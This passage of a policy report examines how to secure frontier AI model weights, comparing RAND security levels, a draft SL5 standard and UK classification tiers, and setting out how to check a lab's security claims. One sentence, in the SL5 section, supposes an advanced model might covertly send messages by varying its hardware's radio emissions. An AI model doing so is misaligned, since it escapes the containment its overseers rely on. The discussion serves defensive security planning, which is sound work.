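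NIST has also drafted a publication on AI data centres, SP 800-239. It describes the threats to these sites and the gaps in their protection, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. The draft is voluntary for private companies, though other NIST publications have later become contract requirements. Its recommendations are basic, so it is unlikely to substitute for either SL5 or TOP SECRET.

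### The draft SL5 standard

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. Their task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though this does not imply their endorsement.

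The draft contains 43 controls in 10 families. All but one come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which many American organisations already use. The exception, an inventory of suppliers, comes from SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk. Thiergart and colleagues start from existing controls and add what SL5 requires. For example, one NIST control requires two people to authorise actions that the organisation chooses. The draft applies this control to operations on the weights and their encryption keys, and requires one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

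SL5 requires far more than these 43 controls. The first version of the standard covers only what a lab must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and ordering chips. The standard's designers plan to base the full version on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, a set of cloud requirements for information up to Secret, and then add rules used for Top Secret information and measures of their own.

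The buildings follow ICD 705, the American directive for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that also blocks sound. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Staff enter through two interlocking doors, and all equipment is wired. When an alarm sounds, guards must respond within five minutes if material is outside approved containers, and within 15 minutes if everything is locked away. Running servers resemble material left outside its container. Five minutes is still long enough to pull a disk from a rack, so physical security has to be combined with encryption.

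In other respects, the draft departs from government practice, sometimes because companies cannot obtain what governments have.

| Subject | US government practice | SL5 draft | Stricter side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the site | Government accreditation | Approval by the company's own security chief or site manager | Government |
| Encryption between sites | Devices with the NSA's Type 1 certificate | Two devices in series from different suppliers, with a lower certificate | Government for each device; the draft for variety |
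| Protected cables | For unencrypted traffic | For all traffic that leaves the site from the systems holding the weights | SL5 draft |
| Radio leakage | Countermeasures for the room | The same, plus shielded racks for those systems | SL5 draft |

Thiergart and colleagues want the shielded racks to weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, though they have not decided whether the full 100 decibels is necessary. They want the racks inside a building that is already shielded, partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's radio emissions.

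Self-approval is the weakest part, because a security chief who refuses to approve a site may delay a product worth billions to their own employer. A TOP SECRET accreditor can also face pressure to approve one, but usually has less at stake commercially. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of private approval among their open questions. But they would repeat staff vetting every 13 months for the most sensitive posts and every 18 months for the least sensitive, far more often than the UK's formal reviews.

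The draft does not copy the government system outright, for several reasons. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said that American clearances take too long for the AI industry and that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much. Many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. To avoid requiring that move, the draft lets a secure office in a city such as San Francisco connect to a distant data centre over encrypted links, while the weights stay in the data centre. It is also unclear whether anyone can secure such a link against a top state attacker.

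The draft goes furthest beyond the public UK baseline in its rules for computers. Nobody may write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights, and every program must first pass testing and carry a digital signature. The AI chips must also protect their memory from the host server, even if an attacker fully controls it. When the draft was written, Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and the manufacturers' threat models excluded physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights, which current chips cannot prevent. Chip designers need years to add such features, so even a government with a room accredited for TOP SECRET can't yet buy chips that meet the draft's requirements.

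In this draft, Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to prevent sabotage of models and research as well as theft, so all outside data stays in a separate area until software has checked it for hidden attacks. They concede that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

A TOP SECRET site and a private SL5 site would therefore have roughly opposite weaknesses. The government site has state vetting, independent accreditation and the strongest encryption devices, but its public rules do not limit what authorised users can do with weights. The private site has those limits but has difficulty with vetting and approval. Putting the draft's computer controls inside an accredited TOP SECRET site would come closer to SL5 than either site alone, though the missing chip features would remain a problem. This would also require a government willing to take part. *Eight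 Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of leading labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

### Where the labs stand

Labs do not publish their RAND levels, and the best public estimate is informal. In the same talk, Thiergart judged that most leading labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were still much lower. She based this on her own contacts with the companies, and labs have had well over a year to improve since then. No newer public estimate of this kind seems to exist.

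The labs' published plans in 2025 were not much more ambitious. Nevo found that Google DeepMind intended to raise its security only to SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures for models with comparable biological or chemical risks. Neither lab's plan aimed for SL5, though these plans may have changed and a lab can do more than it promises.

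Current guidance also suggests that some organisations have not yet reached SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, translates that level into 262 controls, again adapted from SP 800-53, against 31 highly feasible attack methods. The controls are meant to take an organisation six to 12 months to put in place. A lab that began on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027. It would then have between about four months and almost three years to reach SL5 by the task force's target of 2028 or 2029, which is probably too little unless it had already ordered the chips and started on the buildings.

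## Choosing a tier for a particular set of weights

The right protection for a set of weights depends on both the model and what its lab can build. The UK test considers the attackers and the damage from a compromise. RAND's levels help only with the attackers, so anyone choosing a tier has to use the UK text to judge the damage.

### The damage thresholds

The Cabinet Office lists the kinds of damage that belong to each tier. Any one of them is enough to meet that tier's damage threshold. These entries matter most for weights:

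| Kind of damage | OFFICIAL | SECRET | TOP SECRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and safety | Moderate, short-term harm; exceptionally, a threat to life | A direct threat to someone's life, liberty or safety | Possible loss of life |
| Economy | Moderate, short-term damage | Serious damage to the prosperity of the UK or friendly nations | Long-term damage to the UK economy |
| Critical national infrastructure | Moderate damage | Serious damage | No separate entry |
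| Work against terrorism and espionage | No separate entry | Major impairment | Major, long-term impairment |
| National security in general | No separate entry | Serious damage | A direct threat to it, or major, long-term harm |

Threat to life does little to distinguish the tiers. Even OFFICIAL information can threaten a life in exceptional cases, and the possible loss of life listed under TOP SECRET sounds milder than the direct threat to life listed under SECRET. The severity and duration of the damage are better guides. Weights belong at OFFICIAL if their theft would hurt one company's business for a year, while lasting damage to the whole economy points to TOP SECRET.

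Unlike the lower tiers, TOP SECRET also requires that the information directly support or inform the national security of the UK or its allies. A commercial model that terrorists could misuse would threaten national security if it leaked, but it doesn't obviously support or inform national security. The same weights would meet the condition if an intelligence agency used them to analyse its reports. Read literally, the policy could therefore put a very dangerous commercial model at SECRET and a weaker model in government use at TOP SECRET. A government might argue that its tests of the dangerous model inform national security, but this is a better argument for classifying the test results than the weights.

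The Cabinet Office is less clear about how probable the damage has to be. It asks what a compromise "would be likely to result in". Suppose stolen weights have a 1 in 2 chance of reaching a group that wants a biological weapon, the group has a 1 in 5 chance of trying to build one with the model's help, and an attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success. The chance of an attack is then 1 percent. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the theft causes 1,000 deaths on average, although an attack is unlikely. These numbers are invented, but the harms that AI developers worry about are typically rare and very large. The wording for SECRET can cover such harms, because a 1 percent chance of mass killing can reasonably count as a direct threat to life. Requiring the deaths themselves to be likely would put almost every model at OFFICIAL.

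Only the damage that a theft would add counts toward the choice of tier. This is the difference between what people could do with the stolen copy and what they can already do with the guarded public service or with other models. The thief gains a copy that nobody monitors and can retrain it to remove its refusals. The added damage shrinks when another developer publishes an equally capable model, so a tier that was right when it was chosen may later be too high.

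### Whether weights are aggregated data

A language model trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it harmless by itself, may be able to do things that no single document could teach. Government security staff are familiar with a similar problem, where many OFFICIAL records together reveal something that needs stronger protection.

The UK government's *Guidance 1.5* distinguishes aggregation by volume from aggregation by association, in which links between pieces of data make the whole more useful than its parts. Aggregation does not usually change the classification of the parts, and the whole should not usually need a higher tier. However, a new piece of data that results from associations may need a higher tier, especially if it would interest attackers with advanced capabilities.

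Weights fit this exception better than they fit the general rule. Training produces a new file out of associations in the data. The UK government wants to keep the whole at the same tier as its parts so that people can share each part at the appropriate classification. That reason doesn't apply to a model, because nobody can take the chemistry out and share the rest as a separate document. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights, unlike know-how, are a single digital artefact. It therefore makes sense to classify the file as one object, according to what the model can do.

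The comparison is limited because much of the guidance on aggregation concerns personal data, and a model is not a searchable store of its training text. A small model may learn little of value from a sensitive collection, and a large model may be dangerous even if all its training data was public. The aggregation rule allows weights to be placed in a higher tier than their training data, but whether they need to be depends on the damage test.

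The guidance is firmer about data with mixed classifications, which need a system marked with at least the highest of those classifications. Suppose a department fine-tunes, or further trains, an openly released model on 10,000 OFFICIAL documents and 50 SECRET ones. Because models can reproduce passages from their training data, the department should treat the new weights as SECRET. If it can store the changes made by fine-tuning in a separate file, only that file and the combined model need to be SECRET.

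Aggregation by volume matters more for a model's answers. One answer may be OFFICIAL, but tens of millions could help somebody train an imitation of the model, so a department that logs every answer may have to protect the log better than any single entry.

### Three illustrative classifications

No government appears to have published a tier for any of the following models, so these classifications are illustrative. They apply only if a UK department holds a full copy of the weights, because the GSCP does not otherwise cover a private lab's model.

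| Weights | Damage from theft | Likely thieves | Illustrative tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| An openly released model | None, as anyone can download it | None | OFFICIAL, marked for public release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | A direct threat to life | States and criminals, mostly for its general abilities | SECRET |
| GPT-6 Astra | Serious damage to infrastructure and the economy | Capable states, perhaps as a priority | SECRET with extra controls, or TOP SECRET in some government uses |

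### An openly released model

When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody needs to steal them. The department can mark its copy FOR PUBLIC RELEASE, a handling instruction for OFFICIAL information that anyone may distribute. OFFICIAL is the lowest UK tier, but an unmodified public download arguably needs no marking.

The model may still be dangerous, for example if it helps people write malicious software. Marking the department's copy SECRET would not reduce that danger, because criminals have their own copies, and it would inconvenience officials.

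A higher tier makes sense before the release, when a theft could still do damage. The GSCP has an EMBARGOED instruction for information that is sensitive only until a stated time, and the creator can apply it at OFFICIAL or SECRET. A higher tier may also suit a version that the department has fine-tuned on sensitive documents. Even the public version needs protection against tampering if officials rely on it, because an attacker who alters the department's copy could change the advice they get. The department would detect this by comparing its copy with the developer's published original, which doesn't require a secret network.

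Leaked weights are harder to classify. The Cabinet Office exempts OFFICIAL information from controls once it is freely available, but not SECRET information. Only the organisation that created an asset can reclassify it, so a leaked SECRET model would formally remain SECRET until that organisation changed its tier.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and known weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The weapons need not be new. This section uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, as its example and assumes that the model meets this threshold.

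A stolen copy without safeguards would directly threaten life, and it could seriously impair the UK's work against terrorism. Either effect meets the damage threshold for SECRET. The attackers also fit that tier, because a leading model is valuable to a capable state even if that state has no interest in the information about weapons it can provide. The weights could then leak from that state to people who want a weapon.

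The best argument for OFFICIAL is that the people the model would help most probably lack the skill to steal it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to a similar threshold, on the grounds that attackers with low to medium resources gain the most from such a model but are unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal it. This weakens the case for SECRET but doesn't eliminate it, since a more capable group could steal the weights and then publish or sell them. Google DeepMind accepts that such a leak could be highly damaging.

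A department that still prefers OFFICIAL can add controls above the baseline, for example by using a more secure IT system such as Rosa, which the UK government also treats as suitable for SECRET. But if the department passes the weights on, the recipient has to meet only the OFFICIAL baseline unless the department states that more is necessary. A SECRET marking would require the recipient to meet the stronger SECRET baseline.

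The argument for TOP SECRET is that a catastrophic attack would surely count as exceptionally grave harm. But a general commercial model does not directly support or inform national security, so SECRET seems the best fit unless the department uses the model in its own national security work.

### GPT-6 Astra and critical cyber capability

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had run more tests by 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the critical level, the first of the company's models to be rated that high. The rating means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction.

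Theft could lead to attacks on power, water or hospitals, and serious damage to critical national infrastructure is enough for SECRET. AISI's later test supports the rating, since Astra broke into a hardened simulated network in every run it completed. Attackers are also more interested in Astra than in Opus 5.5, because a state that stole it could use it to break into other targets, including other labs.

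However, a stolen hacking model may lose value quickly, because defenders can use the same kind of model to find and repair flaws, leaving fewer for the thief's copy to find. Google DeepMind gives automated defence as a reason not to recommend very high security for models that greatly assist cyber attacks, although it recognises that well-resourced states might want these models. If defenders can repair most systems within weeks, OFFICIAL with added controls may be enough. But hospitals and power companies often take much longer to update their equipment, so choosing OFFICIAL looks too optimistic for now.

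TOP SECRET would be right if a UK agency used Astra to plan its own operations or to search for flaws in the country's most sensitive systems. The model would then directly support national security, and the agency's additions to it might be even more sensitive than the weights. A copy that a department holds only for testing is less likely to support national security directly.

The damage from a compromise of the test copy fits SECRET, but top state attackers may want the copy badly, and SECRET does not assure protection against their best efforts. The GSCP lets the department keep the SECRET marking, which reflects the damage, and add controls from TOP SECRET or the higher RAND levels to address the attackers.

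### The security that developers ask for

The leading developers also base their security for weights on a model's dangerous capabilities, and two of them name RAND. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, but adopts only their goals, not the benchmark measures. Its recommendations are meant as a minimum for the whole industry.

| Developer | Capability of the model | Recommended security | Nearest UK tier by attackers |
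|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Severe misuse in weapons, cyber attacks or manipulation | "Security Level 2+" | OFFICIAL with extra controls |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially speeds up AI development | SL3 | Between OFFICIAL and SECRET |
| Google DeepMind | Can replace any of its teams of AI researchers at similar cost | SL4 | SECRET, in aim |
| Anthropic | Helps with known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | OFFICIAL, perhaps with extra controls |
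| Anthropic | Replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Roughly SL4 | SECRET, in aim |
| Anthropic | Automates or dramatically speeds up top-tier research | Roughly SL4 | SECRET, in aim |

Google DeepMind added Security Level 2+, which builds on SL2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include background checks, insider-risk teams and simulations of attacks by advanced hacking groups. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, earlier versions of the framework recommended only SL2 for the misuse thresholds. The new level matches OFFICIAL better than SL2 does, because the UK also expects insider threats at its lowest tier.

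For both Opus 5.5 and Astra, the damage test points to a higher tier than the developers' frameworks do. For its own models that help with known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which cover misuse by customers as well as theft. Its industry-wide recommendation concentrates on threats from individuals and relatively small teams, with precautions such as central control over software updates. That threat resembles the "automated or opportunist attack" that OFFICIAL systems should stop, whereas a SECRET system would also have to resist capable states.

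Part of the difference comes from how much weight each side gives to the drawbacks of security. Google DeepMind repeatedly weighs the benefits of security against the harm to innovation. The Cabinet Office also wants protection to leave information usable, but it doesn't allow an organisation to drop below a tier's baseline to save money. The developers have more freedom. Google DeepMind can accept weaker security than it recommends if comparable models are no better protected, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The first reason is sound if the comparable models are already public, but less so if they are only badly guarded, because a thief who fails at one lab may fail at the other too.

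The security level Anthropic recommends for automated research doesn't match its stated goal. It wants developers to show that even users backed by top-tier states couldn't do much more harm by stealing the weights, yet it recommends SL4 rather than SL5, the level aimed at those states' top-priority operations. Anthropic may have chosen SL4 because SL5 is so hard to reach, and it adds that the requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers. It is evidently aware of the gap, since its plan as a company includes research into unconventional ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers.

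Anthropic also separates this plan from what it recommends for the industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains the change. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required measures in place in time. It now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. By contrast, a UK department must apply the baseline to a SECRET file even if every other holder of similar information is careless.

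The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides dangerous capabilities into High and Critical. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The earlier start matters because the weights can be stolen from the first days of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company introduced isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network access, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights for Astra. OpenAI also paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

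These measures sound like parts of SL3 and SL4, but a list of measures does not show which attackers they would stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, called for the company to discuss which attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not, which would make comparison with the UK tiers much easier. In May, when OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on Californian and European rules, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach. But on 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A replacement does not seem to have appeared yet, so any comparison with OpenAI's rules may soon need revision.

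A stricter minimum is possible. METR, which evaluates advanced models, wrote its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) as an example for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An undated edition of the example includes security that meets at least the goal of SL3. This would protect every developer that copied it against crime syndicates and insiders, but it would still fall short of SECRET.

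### Who could impose a tier

Under the GSCP, the information creator chooses the tier. The Cabinet Office defines the creator as the person with authority over the creation or distribution of an asset. Other users may challenge a classification with a reasoned argument. If a private lab trained the weights for its own business, the creator is outside government and does not have to use the scheme.

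A department that commissions a model can set the tier in the contract. It is less clear who sets the tier when a lab lends an existing model for testing, because the lab created the weights but the department has to protect its copy. The policy covers assets entrusted to the government but does not explain who classifies a private company's file. Both sides would be wise to agree on the tier in writing before the weights arrive. If a foreign government has already classified the weights and has a reciprocal security agreement with the UK, the department must give them at least the protection of the equivalent UK tier.

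The creator can also add markings that narrow access without changing the tier. RECIPIENTS ONLY limits information to named people, which is useful for weights because the tiers set no maximum number of people with access. UK EYES ONLY applies to SECRET and TOP SECRET information and restricts it by nationality. Putting it on weights from an American lab could exclude the engineers who built the model, unless the creator consents to their access. It would therefore suit only a version that the UK had changed for its own use.

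The UK government has not publicly assigned a tier to model weights. Its 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI is voluntary and does not place weights in the GSCP. The 2026 call for evidence on secure AI infrastructure creates no duties either. An official could not use either document to order a private lab to treat its model as SECRET.

### The civil nuclear precedent

The UK can apply its tiers to private organisations by law, as it does with companies that run civil nuclear sites. The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require these companies to protect sensitive nuclear information under a security plan approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR sets out its policy for classifying that information in *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2024).

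Parliament has defined the information the law covers, which includes anything "capable of use in connection with" enriching uranium. ONR explains which kinds belong in which tier. Each company then writes its own detailed scheme, which its staff use to classify their documents. As under the GSCP, the creator of a document classifies it, but must now use the tiers.

ONR translates the general damage test into terms a nuclear engineer can apply. Information is usually OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE if its loss would affect only one layer of a site's defences. It is usually SECRET if it is detailed enough to help an attacker plan around several layers or prevent an effective security response. For example, a study that confirms which areas of a site are vital to protect is SECRET. TOP SECRET is also possible, but the policy covers it in far less detail.

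The regulator also goes beyond the GSCP baseline where its industry needs more. It expects suitable encryption for all digital nuclear information in storage and in transit, whereas under the general rules for SECRET, the building's security normally protects stored files. Companies must report any actual or suspected theft to ONR as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of learning of it. Both measures would suit weights, because a thief can copy them in minutes.

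A similar law for AI might define sensitive weights by capability, much as the nuclear law defines sensitive information by its possible use. A regulator could then publish thresholds and approve each lab's security plan. SECRET might apply to models that meet OpenAI's Critical level or Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. Documents about a lab's own defences could be classified using the nuclear test of whether information affects one layer of security or several. A list of staff who may approve copies of the weights would be less sensitive than a report on how to bypass the approval system.

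The nuclear precedent is weaker in other respects. Nuclear material falls into fairly stable physical categories, but an AI model can gain abilities after training through better tools or further fine-tuning, so the regulator would have to review tiers far more often. Nuclear operators can sell electricity without exposing their secrets, whereas a lab sells access to the model it has to protect. A SECRET tier would make an ordinary public service almost impossible unless the law treated the service separately from the weights.

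A UK regulator could inspect a data centre in Britain and impose duties on a company's British staff, but it would have little power over a copy of the same weights in another country. A strict tier for the British copy would protect very little if an attacker could more easily steal the foreign one. The UK would need other countries to adopt matching rules, or the government would have to do business only with companies that protect every copy equally.

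## Checking a claim that a lab meets a tier

A lab that claims to protect its weights to the SECRET standard is describing its controls and predicting which attackers they would stop. An assessor can inspect the controls, but the prediction is much harder to check because even governments know only part of what happens to their own classified systems.

### How classified systems have fared

RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It cites 2017 press reports about a breach at the NSA and a collection of CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks had obtained. RAND doesn't give the classification of the material or say who took it. A US court has since convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of passing the tools to WikiLeaks, so that leak came from an insider. RAND also describes Chinese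 hacking groups that repeatedly got hold of software flaws the NSA was keeping secret. They had one of these flaws, EpMe, for at least four years before anyone found out.

The clearest British case involved an insider with access to TOP SECRET files. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Former GCHQ intern jailed for taking top secret files home* (2025) describes a computer science student on a placement at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. On 24 August 2022, two days before his placement ended, he connected his work phone to his workstation, copied top secret files onto the phone and took them home. Police found the files on a hard drive at his home on 22 September. He pleaded guilty, and in June 2025 he was jailed for six years for this offence. According to the BBC's *GCHQ intern who took secret data home jailed*, he said he had acted out of curiosity. His actions risked exposing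 17 colleagues.

Regular access to TOP SECRET requires Developed Vetting, so he had presumably passed it. He had also signed the Official Secrets Act and received induction training. The UK government wants TOP SECRET controls to prevent unauthorised access, detect any compromise and identify those responsible. The police identified him within a month, but by then the files had spent weeks on an ordinary home computer. A month would be long enough to pass on a copy of a model's weights.

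The reports about outside attackers concern the lower two tiers. In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *China Hackers Spied on UK for Over a Decade, Officials Say* (2025) cited anonymous government officials, including two former senior security officials, who said that China had routinely accessed UK government servers for at least ten years and had reached information marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and SECRET. The Straits Times' *China spied on British govt servers for 10 years, sources say* (2025) adds that this included policy documents, private communications and some diplomatic cables. The officials did not believe that China had reached top secret information. A government spokesman replied that the "most sensitive" information and its systems were not known to have been compromised, but did not address the claims about the lower tiers.

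These reports don't establish that anyone broke into an accredited SECRET network. The attackers may have found SECRET files on a system that should never have held them, in which case a better SECRET network would not have helped. If they did break into an accredited SECRET network, the UK government already accepts that risk at SECRET.

One of the officials also described a London data centre that stored some sensitive government information and was sold to an entity aligned with China. Ministers briefly proposed destroying the site before the government secured it in another way. An assessor who inspects only a lab's locks and software would miss this kind of ownership problem.

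Dominic Cummings, a former senior adviser to Boris Johnson, made a more serious claim about TOP SECRET material, saying that China had obtained STRAP intelligence. The BBC's *Cabinet Office rejects Cummings' China breach claim* reports that the Cabinet Office called this untrue. Ciaran Martin, who led the NCSC until August 2020, told the BBC that the NCSC would have led any investigation and that there had been none. He added that the systems that hold such material are built and monitored quite differently from ordinary internet-based ones. Most of the public testimony contradicts Cummings, but nobody outside government can check it.

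In December 2025, the government confirmed that outsiders had hacked Foreign Office systems that October (Computer Weekly, *UK government confirms Foreign Office cyber attack*, 2025). A minister said it was not clear who had done it, although press reports blamed a Chinese group. It is also unclear which tier the attackers reached.

### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

These cases can't show how often attacks on each tier succeed, because the public knows neither how many attacks were attempted nor how many succeeded. Competent spies hide their successes, and governments that discover them often have good reasons to keep quiet.

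Suppose the public knows of two breaches at a tier. If half of all breaches become public, there were four in total. If only one in 50 does, there were 100. If attackers made between 200 and 10,000 attempts, the success rate lies between 0.04 percent and 50 percent. These figures are invented, but real estimates would also span a wide range.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. The GCHQ student lived in Rochdale, where the police could search his home and prosecutors could bring him to court. A foreign intelligence officer who breaks in from abroad will probably never stand trial. The public record may therefore overstate insiders' share of the problem at TOP SECRET.

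A lab's lack of known breaches is weak evidence that it meets a tier. RAND notes that most advanced attackers stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a state broke into a lab two years ago, and that the lab would have a 20 percent chance of noticing each year. After two years without an alarm, the chance that the state got in is still about 22 percent, so an assessor has to look at how the lab would detect a theft.

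### How the UK checks its own systems

At SECRET and TOP SECRET, the main check is accreditation, which applies to a particular IT system rather than the whole organisation. A lab might have one accredited room for a defence contract and keep its weights elsewhere. The assessor should ask which system the accreditation covers, when it was granted and what the lab has changed since.

The Government Security Group's *GovS 007* (2021), the security standard for government departments, requires that contractors who process or store material at SECRET or above on their own sites be considered for Facility Security Clearance, a further check on their premises that was long known as List X. Departments must also set minimum security terms in the contract, check frequently that the supplier still meets them, and require the supplier to report incidents or changes to its security.

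List X clearance is for companies that hold classified government material. A lab that holds only its own weights normally has no such material, so a claim that its building "meets List X" probably means it has copied some of the security measures. The lab can settle the question by naming the clearance and the government contract behind it.

The Government Security Group expects at least three levels of assurance. The managers who run a system check it first. People who work for senior management but are independent of those managers check it next, followed by an independent body such as internal audit or the National Audit Office (NAO). At a lab, these might be the security team, a separate risk department and an outside assessor. A claim checked only by the security team deserves the least trust, however good the team is, because it is assessing its own work.

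In 2023 the Cabinet Office introduced GovAssure, under which government departments assess their critical systems against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework and independent reviewers check the results. In January 2025 the NAO, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that GovAssure's reviews of 58 critical systems had found significant gaps, including weaknesses in basic controls.

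The UK controls table cites the Cyber Assessment Framework only at OFFICIAL, so these results probably apply more to OFFICIAL than to the higher tiers. They still show that departments can fall well short of mandatory rules, so a lab makes only a weak claim when it says it is as secure as a government department.

### The missing certifier

RAND's scheme has no equivalent of an accreditor. Nobody licenses the term "SL3", so a lab, its consultants and its customers can each use it differently.

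In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American compliance regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and identified four elements that an effective regime needs. If one of them is weak, fewer organisations comply and security gaps become more frequent. They did not study the UK tiers or the RAND levels, but the four elements are a convenient way to compare the two.

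| Element | UK tiers, for government information | RAND levels |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership with authority and expertise | The Government Chief Security Officer, and an accountable head in each department | None outside the lab |
| Security requirements | Mandatory baselines | Voluntary benchmarks |
| Verification | Accreditation, contractor checks, GovAssure | Whatever tests the lab arranges |
| Enforcement | Contract terms; disciplinary or criminal penalties for individuals | None, unless a law or contract adopts the levels |

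RAND's levels are complete in only one of the four rows, so a claim of "SL4" on a company's website has far less backing than an accreditation certificate. RAND never meant the levels to be a compliance regime, so these gaps are not a flaw in them.

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to strengthen security at American AI developers. In the strictest, Congress would make security standards compulsory for high-risk developers. These developers would be inspected by a new institute in the Commerce Department and face independent government penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. Those that failed could have their operations suspended. Mitch and colleagues think this option is the most likely to protect against states, but it would also cost the industry the most.

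The second option would authorise developers to sell to the federal government if they met certain standards, but it wouldn't cover companies that didn't want the business. The third is a certificate from an industry consortium, which would know the technology well but might keep its standards low to attract members. In the last option, companies would regulate themselves with government help, such as access to government penetration testing and staff vetting. This would place no burden on developers, but their security would probably remain uneven.

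The UK already has rough equivalents of both a compulsory scheme and one that labs can avoid. Its nuclear security law resembles the first, and facility clearance resembles the second, because a lab can avoid it by turning down classified work. If certificates for the RAND levels ever appear, an assessor should ask who issues them. A consortium that depends on its members' fees may be more lenient about SL4 than a government inspector who can close a site.

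### The evidence to ask for, in order

Suppose a lab wants to lend a model to a UK department and says it already protects the weights to the SECRET standard. The department can test this claim in five steps. The order matters because even a thorough test of one server proves little if nobody knows where the other copies are.

The department should first ask for the lab's inventory of copies of the weights, including those held by cloud providers or outside evaluators, with the location of each copy and the person responsible for it. To check the inventory, the department can pick a few entries and find the actual files, then pick a few servers and look for copies the lab forgot to list. If a search turns up an unlisted copy, the rest of the assessment should wait until the lab can explain it.

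Next, the lab should name the category of attacker it expects to stop, give a date and say whether the claim covers insiders. "State-level security" is too vague, because it could mean either OC4 or OC5. For a comparison with SECRET, the lab would have to claim to stop attackers close to OC4. If it can name only criminals and disgruntled staff, it is describing SL3, and the department can end the check there or ask for additional measures.

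The third step is to see the results of tests by people who know how states operate. RAND requires more of testers at higher levels. SL2 requires outside reviews. SL3 requires an elite, well-funded external team that sees the design and the code, and also tests physical entry and what an insider could do. SL4 adds a requirement that testers have experience dealing with intelligence agencies, and it includes regular manual and automated attempts to smuggle the weights out.

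Even a good test is much smaller than the attack it imitates. Six testers working for four weeks put in 24 person-weeks, while an OC4 operation with 100 people working for a year puts in 5,200. The testers can make up part of the difference because they see the design and the code, which an attacker might need months to work out. But the lab learns much less if they fail to get in than if they succeed. The department should also read the rules of the test, because a contract may forbid bribery, burglary or attacks on suppliers for legal reasons, and an OC4 operation could use all three.

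If the lab claims that its network is isolated, the department should ask how often the isolation has failed. Many networks for Secret and Top Secret information run automatic tests to see whether anything can reach the internet. One of RAND's experts said that unintended communications occurred on such networks about 300 times a year. A lab that reports none may have a better network than the government's, but more likely it isn't looking hard enough. RAND also cites a count of 17 malware families, found over 15 years, that used USB devices to get into isolated networks. Researchers suspected that states were behind all of them, and many had run for years before anyone noticed.

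The fourth item is a list of exceptions. Experts told RAND that even systems with several layers of protection may have "break glass" accounts, which give certain people emergency access to sensitive material, sometimes including all the encryption keys. These accounts may belong to engineers or to a legal department that knows little about security. Other exceptions include old software that the lab can't update and devices allowed into restricted rooms. Each exception needs a reason, an end date and a substitute control. The GCHQ case shows why devices belong on the list. The student's workstation let him copy top secret files onto his phone, whether or not anyone had approved the phone. An empty list is suspicious in any organisation with more than a few dozen staff.

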